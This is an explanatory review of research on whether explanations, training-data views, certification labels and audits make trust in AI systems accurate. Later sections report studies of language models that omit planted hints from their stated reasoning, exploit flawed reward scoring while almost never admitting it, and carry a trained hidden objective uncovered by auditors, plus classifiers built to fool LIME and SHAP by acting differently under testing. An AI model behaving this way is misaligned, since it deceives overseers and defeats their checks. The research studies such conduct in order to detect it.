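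Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience took part. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes, chose one of several marked areas on a map for a patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw one in text, pictures or both. The AI was wrong in four of the eight rounds.

No type of explanation improved any of the study's four measures of appropriate or calibrated trust. Officers who saw both text and pictures reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But there were only 12 officers, split into four groups, and the difference did not appear among the 180 other participants. Twelve of those 180 said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work, much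 as the cost account predicts.

The experiment made it hard for explanations to help. Nobody can know where a patrol would have done most good, so the researchers decided in advance which answers counted as right. The AI was right in two of the four rounds where they gave it good data about the area, and in two of the four where its data were poor. A participant who sensibly trusted it more when it had better data would therefore have gained nothing. Someone who followed the investigation notes every time would have been right in five rounds, whereas the officers averaged four and the other participants three. The lack of any benefit is therefore weak evidence about how explanations would work when there is a usable sign of a good answer.

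Most of the officers did not reject the system as biased, although the title might suggest that they did. Before the experiment, the officers rated their trust in predictive policing at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.3 for the other participants. One officer gave it a 2 and wrote that using AI for this purpose was "fundamentally wrong".

Whether that officer's trust was badly calibrated depends on which of Fok's two ways of grading reliance we use. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. By that standard, refusing all of the AI's advice was a mistake in half the rounds. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following the advice was a sensible policy given what the person knew, and by that standard the refusal is easier to defend. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research showing that predictive policing can send officers back to the same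 neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. Police find more crime where they patrol more, and the program then learns from their records.

An explanation of one prediction does not answer the objection that past crime reports give a distorted picture of crime. The explanation might accurately list those reports as the most important factor. Someone who is not persuaded by it, because they know the reports are distorted, has understood it correctly.

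Still, low trust in a flawed system does not prove good calibration, because a person who distrusts all AI would give the same answers. A calibrated officer would trust the system more if someone corrected the records, or in districts where the records were sound. The experiment had no corrected system for comparison, so it cannot show whether the sceptics were responding to the bias or to the idea of a computer doing police work.

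## Whether seeing data, evidence or audit results makes trust more accurate

Someone who suspects that a predictive policing system was trained on distorted crime records would learn more by examining the records than by reading an explanation of one prediction. Researchers have tested how people respond to evidence such as a sample of the training data, a label showing that the system has passed an audit, or the documents behind an answer. What people see often changes how much they trust a system. There is much less evidence that it makes their trust more accurate, mainly because few of the experiments included a system that deserved less trust than it appeared to.

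### Looking at the training data

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a prototype website for an AI that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. They told participants that the AI had learned from nearly 10,000 images, which volunteers had labelled as joyful, sad, angry and so on. There was no AI, so the researchers could decide what each participant saw. They varied three features, which gave 24 combinations (2 × 4 × 3).

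| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Quality of the labels | A snapshot of happy and sad faces with every label right, or with half of them wrong |
| Source of the labels | A video of a crowd worker labelling faces; a labelling tool that participants could see but not use; an invitation to label some faces; a requirement to label them |
| Examples of the AI's results | None; four faces, all read correctly; four faces, with the two white ones read correctly and the two Black ones wrongly |

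Participants easily recognised the bad labels. Those who saw good labels rated the training data about 3 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible trusted the AI more. The source of the labels made no difference, perhaps because the contrast between good and bad labels was obvious.

Chen and Sundar measured how competent and reliable people believed the AI was, how emotionally attached they were to it, and how willing they were to follow its advice. The table shows how competent people believed the AI was, on a scale from 1 to 7, grouped by their opinion of the data.

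| Results that participants saw | Data rated low | Data rated medium | Data rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Right for all faces | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Right for white faces only | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

When people had seen no results, their opinion of the training data made a large difference to how much they trusted the AI. It mattered less after they had seen accurate results, and hardly at all after they had seen the AI misread Black faces. This is sensible, since training data is only indirect evidence of how well a system works.

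Among people who saw biased results, good labels still raised the other two measures. Willingness to follow the AI's advice rose by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, and emotional attachment rose too. Chen and Sundar's summary, that credible data increases trust "but not when the system shows bias", is therefore true only of belief in the AI's competence. A participant might doubt that competence and still be more inclined to follow the AI because its data looked good. The researchers saw a danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much even when it makes obvious errors. They suggest that participants may have dismissed two misread faces as a one-time mistake.

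The estimates rest on a correlation between credibility and trust, because the researchers varied the labels but only measured how credible people found the data. They also used a questionnaire to measure willingness to follow advice, so the answers may not match what people would do.

Some faults in training data are harder to spot than a wrong label, such as "sad" on a smiling face. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Sundar and Jang, 2025) reports three further experiments, with 769 people and a similar prototype. In some versions, the training images paired happy faces with white people and sad faces with Black people. In others, one race was missing. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants did not suspect bias in the data until they saw the AI misread Black faces. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias,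 especially when all the unhappy faces were Black.

Every label in such a set can be correct, because the fault is in the pattern across the images. To find it, a person has to sort the faces by race and emotion and compare the totals, just as the auditor of the detection aid had to count images by lighting conditions. Few people do this when looking at a screen of photographs. Access to the data is therefore not enough for users to judge it, and someone may need to do the counting for them.

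### Reading a description of the data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) took datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues had designed for developers, and rewrote them as questions and answers for ordinary users. The answers covered how developers had collected the data, which groups of people it represented, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. Bar charts showed the mix of people, so users didn't have to count for themselves.

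Twenty-seven people read these descriptions for four imaginary systems. Nine had experience with machine learning, eight had a technical background but no machine learning experience, and ten had neither. Two of the systems, one that advised on bail and one that recognised facial expressions, had data with clear warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced groups. The data for the other two, a university admissions system and a speaker recognition system, was fairly balanced.

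Participants trusted the systems with flawed data less than the others, with median trust scores of 26.5 and 31 on a scale from 6 to 42. Experts and beginners did not differ significantly. Twelve people said the charts and figures gave them a clear picture of possible biases, which suggests that a summary can reveal a pattern that people miss in a set of photographs.

However, the flawed data always belonged to the bail and facial expression systems. Participants may have trusted these less because of their purpose, since people can object to a computer advising on bail however good its data is. Nobody rated a system without reading a description, so the experiment also cannot show whether the descriptions raised or lowered trust overall. Even the systems with flawed data scored above the scale's midpoint of 24. The systems were imaginary and had no record of right and wrong answers, so nobody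 can tell whether those scores were too high.

In the interviews, 22 of the 27 people said their trust depended on the content of the descriptions. One of them welcomed the openness but pointed out that honesty about a system's specifications "doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". The other five trusted the systems more simply because a description existed, which they took as a sign that the organisation was being open. A developer with poor data could gain such people's trust by publishing the details.

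Information can also reduce trust for weak reasons. One participant had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and lost confidence after learning that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had done it. Using people to label data is normal, so this alone was no reason to trust the system less. In an earlier round of interviews, one of two machine learning experts feared that if developers list known problems, people will complain about the dataset whether or not the system is fair.

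Five years later, in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), the same researchers, Anik and Bunt, compared short and detailed descriptions of training data in a study of 32 people. The detailed descriptions led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Hiding the details until participants asked for them did not reduce the effort, but it made participants feel they had learned more.

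Both versions described the same data, so the systems deserved the same trust whichever version people read. The results are therefore not a clear argument for giving more detail. In a later discussion of the experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that people may have overestimated how well they understood the systems. They had tried to measure real understanding by asking participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, but this was a poor test because people drew different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Some participants also read only parts of the detailed descriptions, perhaps the parts that supported their first impression.

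The short descriptions sometimes left people doubtful, which could mean that the descriptions failed to inform them or that they were responding appropriately to thin evidence. Anik and Bunt propose that designers ask what could go wrong if an explanation "works too well". They also suggest warning labels. For example, a description of training data could state that it helps people assess the data's coverage and limits but does not verify individual predictions. Participants in their study made no decisions with consequences, so nobody yet knows whether such a warning would reduce overreliance.

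### Knowing only that an audit took place

Many people will not read even a short description of the data. A certification label takes much less effort to read, because it shows only that somebody has checked the system against certain criteria. Knowles and Richards recommended displaying certificates to the public, but had not tested whether doing so affects trust.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested this with Switzerland's existing Digital Trust Label. To earn it, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender.

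Each person in the survey chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label, told people that the AI had earned it, and asked for the ratings again.

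| | Before the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. But everyone rated the same AI twice, and the label was the only new information, so participants could easily have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings. No comparison group gave second ratings without seeing a label. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, although researchers independent of it designed the study and analysed the results.

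It is also unclear whether the label gave people a good reason for greater trust. Its "reliability" criteria include keeping the service running, and none of the examples that Scharowski and colleagues give concerns how often an AI is right. A patient who learns that someone has audited an AI's data protection might reasonably feel safer about her medical records, but she would have no new reason to believe its diagnosis. Lee and See's idea of specificity implies that evidence about one function should change trust only in that function.

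Some interviewees noticed this gap. They wanted to know how accurate the AI was, and worried that a label without that information could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label defines it. In the survey, 81 percent preferred an AI with a label to one without, but only 55 percent thought that the label dealt with their concerns about AI. Most wanted a government body (49 percent) or a non-governmental organisation (37 percent) to award it, and just 5 percent wanted a company to. Verma and colleagues likewise observe that outsiders do not find a company's internal audits credible.

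De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in the three experiments of *Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. They randomly assigned people to see a label or no label, so nobody compared the same AI with and without one. The main example was MyJob, a fictional system that decides which job applicants to invite for an interview.

In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised belief in the system's competence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and intention to use it by a similar amount. The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The plain label raised belief in the system's competence by 2.1 points and the fuller one by 2.6. The researchers recruited these participants through social media and direct messages,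 and many were students.

The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The label's effect was smaller in this group, at about 0.8 points, but still clear. It was about the same for MyJob, a high-stakes system, as for a low-stakes music recommender. In the Swiss survey, by contrast, the label had more effect when the stakes were high.

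Labelling one system can also lower trust in another that has no label. In the third experiment, everyone rated two systems. Some people saw a label on one of them, while others saw no labels. People who saw the label rated the other system's competence at 3.9 on average, compared with 4.2 among people who saw no labels. Their intention to use it was lower by about the same amount.

Whether people should trust a system less for lacking a label depends on why it has none. Suppose 60 of 100 hiring systems are sound, and an audit passes every sound system and no others. If all 100 developers apply, none of the 40 unlabelled systems is sound, and people are right to distrust them. Now suppose only ten developers apply, six of them with sound systems. Of the 94 systems left without a label, 54 (57 percent) are sound, barely below the 60 percent in the whole market, so the lack of a label is almost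 no reason for distrust. De Almeida and colleagues told participants only that the system had not received a label, so participants could not know whether it had failed an audit or never been audited. Scharowski and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in voluntary labels.

None of these label experiments tested a system that did not deserve its label. The systems were imaginary, and participants learned nothing about how well they performed. The results therefore show that labels raise trust, but not that they make it more accurate. If a label raised trust equally in good and bad systems, people would be no better at telling the two apart, and they would trust the bad ones more than they should.

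The closest thing to a test of an undeserved label is Chen and Sundar's study of a racially biased AI with well-labelled data. The good data made people more willing to follow the AI even though its results were bad. A certificate might have the same effect, even after users have seen a system make mistakes. This is only a guess, because a snapshot of labelled faces differs from an auditor's verdict, but it is a reason to test labels on faulty systems before relying on them.

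### Data and model side by side

Answering CSET's question requires comparing seeing a system's data with understanding how it reaches its conclusions. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison with 70 healthcare workers and trainees, most of them in their twenties. Participants used a system that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 Pima Indian women. The records had several faults, such as a suspicious number of zeros among the measurements. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three displays.

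| Display | What it showed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Extreme and unbalanced values, the spread of each measurement, and a score for overall data quality | 25 |
| Model | The factors that most influenced predictions, and simple rules that approximated the model's decisions | 27 |
| Combined | Everything in both | 18 |

All three displays also showed the model's accuracy, which was 80 percent at the start. Participants had 15 minutes to raise it by changing the training data. They could remove a measurement, exclude some patients (such as those over 80), or let the software correct common faults. The system then retrained the model and updated the display.

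Sixteen of the 18 people who used the combined display improved the model's accuracy, and the group's final results were significantly better than those of either of the other two groups. People in this group also found the task more demanding and spent longer looking at the display.

The comparison between the data and model displays is less clear. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25 percent of the data group and 40 percent of the model group improved the model. These percentages match the group sizes only if they are swapped (10 of 25 in the data group and 16 of 27 in the model group), so the data display's apparent advantage may be a reporting error. When people changed the data by hand, 64 percent of attempts succeeded with the data display, 46 percent with the model display and 75 percent with both, but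 the researchers did not test these differences statistically.

Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers suggest why the model display helped less. Sixteen found information about the model insufficient by itself. They already had opinions about which factors matter in diabetes, and could not tell from a ranking of those factors what to change. One person saw the accuracy rise after a change but could not work out why from the explanations. Information about the data showed people things they could change, such as an implausible zero they could remove.

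Whether people saw the data, the model or both had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the system (p = 0.85) or on how well they understood it. Bhattacharya and colleagues were reassured that the extra effort of the combined display did not reduce trust. With only 18 to 27 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It does show that a display can help people improve a system without making them trust it noticeably more.

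Even a clear difference in trust would not have shown which display made trust more accurate, because participants never had to accept or reject predictions about patients, and the researchers could not count how often they accepted right and wrong ones. Participants were repairing a model, as a developer would, and did not have to decide whether to depend on it, as an operator does. They could also make several attempts and keep the most accurate, so part of the improvement may have been luck. The combined display contained more information than either of the others, so its advantage may come from the amount of information as well as the mixture.

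Some interviewees said that making changes had increased their trust, including one who had removed the extreme values. Deleting such values may well correct errors in the records, but it could also make the model worse for patients whose measurements really are unusual. Others were less confident and feared that a wrong change would lead to poor predictions. Several suggested that colleagues should review or approve changes first. That would make one person's inspection of the data more like an audit, because a group would check the work and users would rely on the group's judgement.

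### Evidence for a particular answer

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared how people use explanations and evidence for individual answers. They asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict (true or false) and how certain it was. They could also open the two documents the model had used.

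One claim was that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without producing as much energy as was used to build it. The model judged this false, with 31 percent certainty. One of the documents showed that the claim came from a misleading quotation. The original text said that a windmill on a bad site might never make up the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Someone who opened the document could confirm the verdict without knowing anything about the model.

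The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, all of which saw the model's verdict and certainty score. One group also read an explanation of why the model had reached its verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and score. Everyone had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

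Because half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, this experiment could measure whether people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, which the label studies could not do.

| What participants saw besides the evidence | Used the AI's verdict when right | Used it when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
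| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

In every group, people used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed this or how often people used the AI's verdicts overall. A written explanation therefore seems to add little to people's ability to judge an answer when they can consult the evidence. Unlike some written explanations in earlier experiments, these did not mislead people. Warren and colleagues suggest that these explanations were easier to check because they referred to specific parts of the documents.

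Participants said they used the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more often than anything else. People with a real explanation used it in about 60 percent of decisions. Across all the groups, people cited the AI's bare verdict in 41 percent of decisions and their own knowledge in 20 percent. Among those who read about the model's uncertainty, the difference between how often people used the evidence and the explanation was not statistically significant.

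People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. Of those without one, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. This did no measurable harm, but the researchers had checked and edited the explanations. They warn that explanations quoting evidence selectively could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are long.

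People who trusted the AI less used the evidence more (r = −0.29), and people who trusted it more used its explanations more (r = 0.26). Both relationships are fairly weak, with trust accounting for about 8 and 7 percent of the variation. It is also unclear whether trust affected use or use affected trust, because participants answered the trust questions after finishing the task. Some may have checked the documents because they distrusted the AI, while others may have lost trust when they found that a document contradicted its verdict. Participants' comments include examples of both.

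The experiment does not show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group could open the documents. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. Those participants followed the links only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so they may have responded more to the names of the sources than to their content. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. The documents were in the same window as the AI's answer, which made checking much easier. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people check more when it takes less effort.

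People who saw the evidence still relied on some poor clues. They accepted 63 percent of the verdicts that the AI was more certain about and 47 percent of the others, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certain verdicts were wrong just as often as uncertain ones. Evidence can also mislead people if they cannot tell where it comes from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants guessed which documents were reliable, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics.

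*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints the study as a chapter. Both publications report results from the same 208 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The fact-checking experiment measured reliance better than the diabetes experiment did, but it is further from CSET's question. A document about windmills can help a user decide whether a claim about windmills is true, but she has to check the model's next answer separately. The document also doesn't show what data the model learned from or how often it misreads documents, which an audit could establish.

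Good evidence may even make trust in the AI unnecessary, because people can use the evidence to settle the matter themselves. In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added the five-minute limit.

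An operator in the field would rarely have that option. With the detection aid, the nearest equivalent to opening the documents would be searching the whole image herself, and the army bought the aid to save her that work. The healthcare workers and fact-checkers in these two experiments worked alone at a screen, had minutes to spare, and had nobody depending on their decisions. Neither experiment tested a military team, whose members have to decide quickly and act on one another's decisions.

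## Whether explanations and audits can themselves be believed

Warren and colleagues checked the explanations in their fact-checking experiment before anyone used them, but few operators get explanations that have already been checked. An explanation may list reasons that had nothing to do with the system's output, and an auditor may approve a system after seeing very little of it. Someone who trusts a system because of such an explanation or audit can be right only by luck.

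### Testing an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a reader. A doctor can judge whether a program's stated reason makes medical sense, but not whether the program used it.

Testers can check an explanation by changing something that mattered according to the explanation and seeing whether the output changes too. Suppose the detection aid raises an alert with a score of 0.80, and the explanation attributes it to the heat signature and the tracks. A tester erases both from the image. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall to about 0.20, the aid's score with neither cue. If it falls only to 0.75, something else is setting off the alert, perhaps a date stamp that appeared on most of the training images with vehicles in them. A large fall is harder to interpret,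 because an image with erased patches is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might lower the score.

Testers can also change the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should change greatly, and the maps from some methods did. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.

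The researchers pointed out that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. This helps explain why a bad map can be convincing. If the picture shows a bird, a map that traces the bird's outline seems to confirm that the network was using the bird. Passing the test doesn't prove a method is faithful, because the test catches only maps that are insensitive to what the model has learned.

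A dishonest developer can also fool an explanation tool by building a model that behaves differently when the tool is testing it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on two widely used attribution tools. Both tools feed a model many altered versions of an input and record how its output changes, but many of the altered versions do not resemble real records. The paper's classifiers decided real cases by race and switched to a harmless factor whenever an input looked artificial. The tools often gave the harmless factor as the main reason for the decisions.

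### Reasons in a language model's own words

Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Both models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it in their step-by-step explanations. Across 13 tasks, planted influences of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

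Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use much the same method. They ask a question twice, once plainly and once with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of its answer would mention the hint.

faithfulness score = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

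If a model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of them, it scores 25 percent.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, applied this test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader cannot take length as a sign that a chain of thought is faithful.

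The team also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases. In most of the tasks, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time, so an auditor who relied on their written reasoning would have missed nearly all of the exploitation.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports newer results that separate the reasoning a model writes before answering from the answer itself. The difference between the two was extreme in three of the models.

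| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An auditor who could read these models' reasoning would nearly always learn about the hint, while a user who read only the answer would almost never do so. The percentages for reasoning are far higher than those Chen, Benton and colleagues found, but the models and graders were different, so the increase may not mean that models in general have become more faithful.

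How faithful a model's reasoning appears depends heavily on the grader. In *Lie to Me*, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful, while an automated method that included keyword matching gave 82.6 percent. Their largest disagreement, 43 percentage points, was over hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion. Such cases are hard to grade because the reasoning can mention that the user prefers option B, then argue for B on other grounds without acknowledging that the preference had any effect.

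In every model family tested, explanations also mentioned hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving broken rules. This is a problem for people who use a chatbot to check their own opinions, because they most need to know whether it agreed with them only because they had stated a view.

A model's internal activity can reveal influences on its answer before the model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, simple programs that make predictions from this activity. Probes applied before the model had written a word predicted whether it would use a hint. They did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

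These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence that explanations help people predict a model's answers, because a list of reasons can be accurate in most cases and still leave out one influence. The hint tests do not measure how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, since researchers plant the influence. But they show that a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a model has left something out, which matters most when the missing influence is the one causing mistakes.

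### False answers with convincing explanations

An explanation can also make false claims about the world. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, measured how much harm this does. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could change each rating after seeing feedback from an AI. Half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is true", and others also saw a reason. To produce the false reasons, the researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a false headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because...", or did the reverse for a true one.

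A false verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points. Adding a false reason raised it by another 0.3 points. False verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and false reasons lowered it further.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an estimated 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less reliable than the other because the researchers had not planned it. The difference may also partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline can lower her rating only a little when an honest AI confirms her doubts, but she can raise it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts them.

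Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though they may have been overconfident about their knowledge.

People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the false explanation's reasoning was invalid than when it was valid. Suppose a false headline says that a mayor has resigned, and the explanation is that she faced heavy criticism. Even if the criticism was real, it doesn't follow that she resigned. Readers can spot this kind of gap without the outside knowledge they would need to spot an invented fact. This fits Fok's argument that explanations help only when their content gives people something to check.

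Danry and colleagues removed incoherent explanations before the experiment, so they tested the more coherent of GPT-3's deceptive explanations. Newer models write far more convincingly. One of the paper's printed trivia examples also treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The mistake does not affect the results for news headlines, but it shows how easily people checking for errors can miss one in a confident explanation.

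### What an auditor's access allows

Audits can mislead in much the same way, because a careless inspection and a careful one may produce the same certificate. Suppose 60 of 100 hiring systems are sound. A rigorous auditor certifies 57 of the sound systems and 4 of the 40 unsound ones, so a certified system has a 93 percent chance of being sound (57 out of 61). A lax auditor certifies the same 57 but also 32 unsound ones, so certification raises the chance only from 60 to 64 percent (57 out of 89).

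The two auditors differ partly in how much of the system they can examine. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a goal that its users would not want and to avoid revealing it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. The researchers gave the model invented documents about the supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks, for example by suggesting chocolate even in dishes that it would spoil.

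Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components, some of which match a recognisable concept. They also tried prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal, and searched the training data, where the invented documents described the quirks in plain language. A team could use interpretability tools to find suspicious concepts, then trace those concepts to their source in the documents.

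The experiment supports deeper access for auditors, but it was small. If one of four equally skilled teams had failed by chance, the probability that it would be the team with restricted access was one in four. All three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so it is unclear which helped more. The training data also contained unusually clear evidence, because it included documents describing the model's goal. There might be no such documents for a harmful goal that developed by accident.

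### New York City's hiring law

Even an auditor with full access finds only what the standard requires her to look for. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and genders. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool invites 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women to interview, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless for finding good candidates. The audits don't measure discrimination against disabled or older applicants.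 The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the lack of a published audit does not prove that an employer broke it. A company that publishes nothing may be ignoring the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool isn't covered. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, and the title refers to this problem.

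The city's enforcement did little to clear up the doubt. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department in charge. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years.

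The law relied on complaints from applicants. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, and the department had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose the tool or post an audit. This explains the small number of complaints better than applicant satisfaction does.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and did not review the bias audits adequately. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Knowles and Richards argued that people can trust a system of rules if they can see that somebody enforces it. New York's system gave people little reason to trust it in its first two years. It is more encouraging that the Comptroller audited the enforcer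 and exposed the weak enforcement.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Claims about advanced AI companies' systems are harder to check, because much of the evidence is secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, with different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

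Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can check its reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

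METR had much deeper access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the study. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

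METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On one index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

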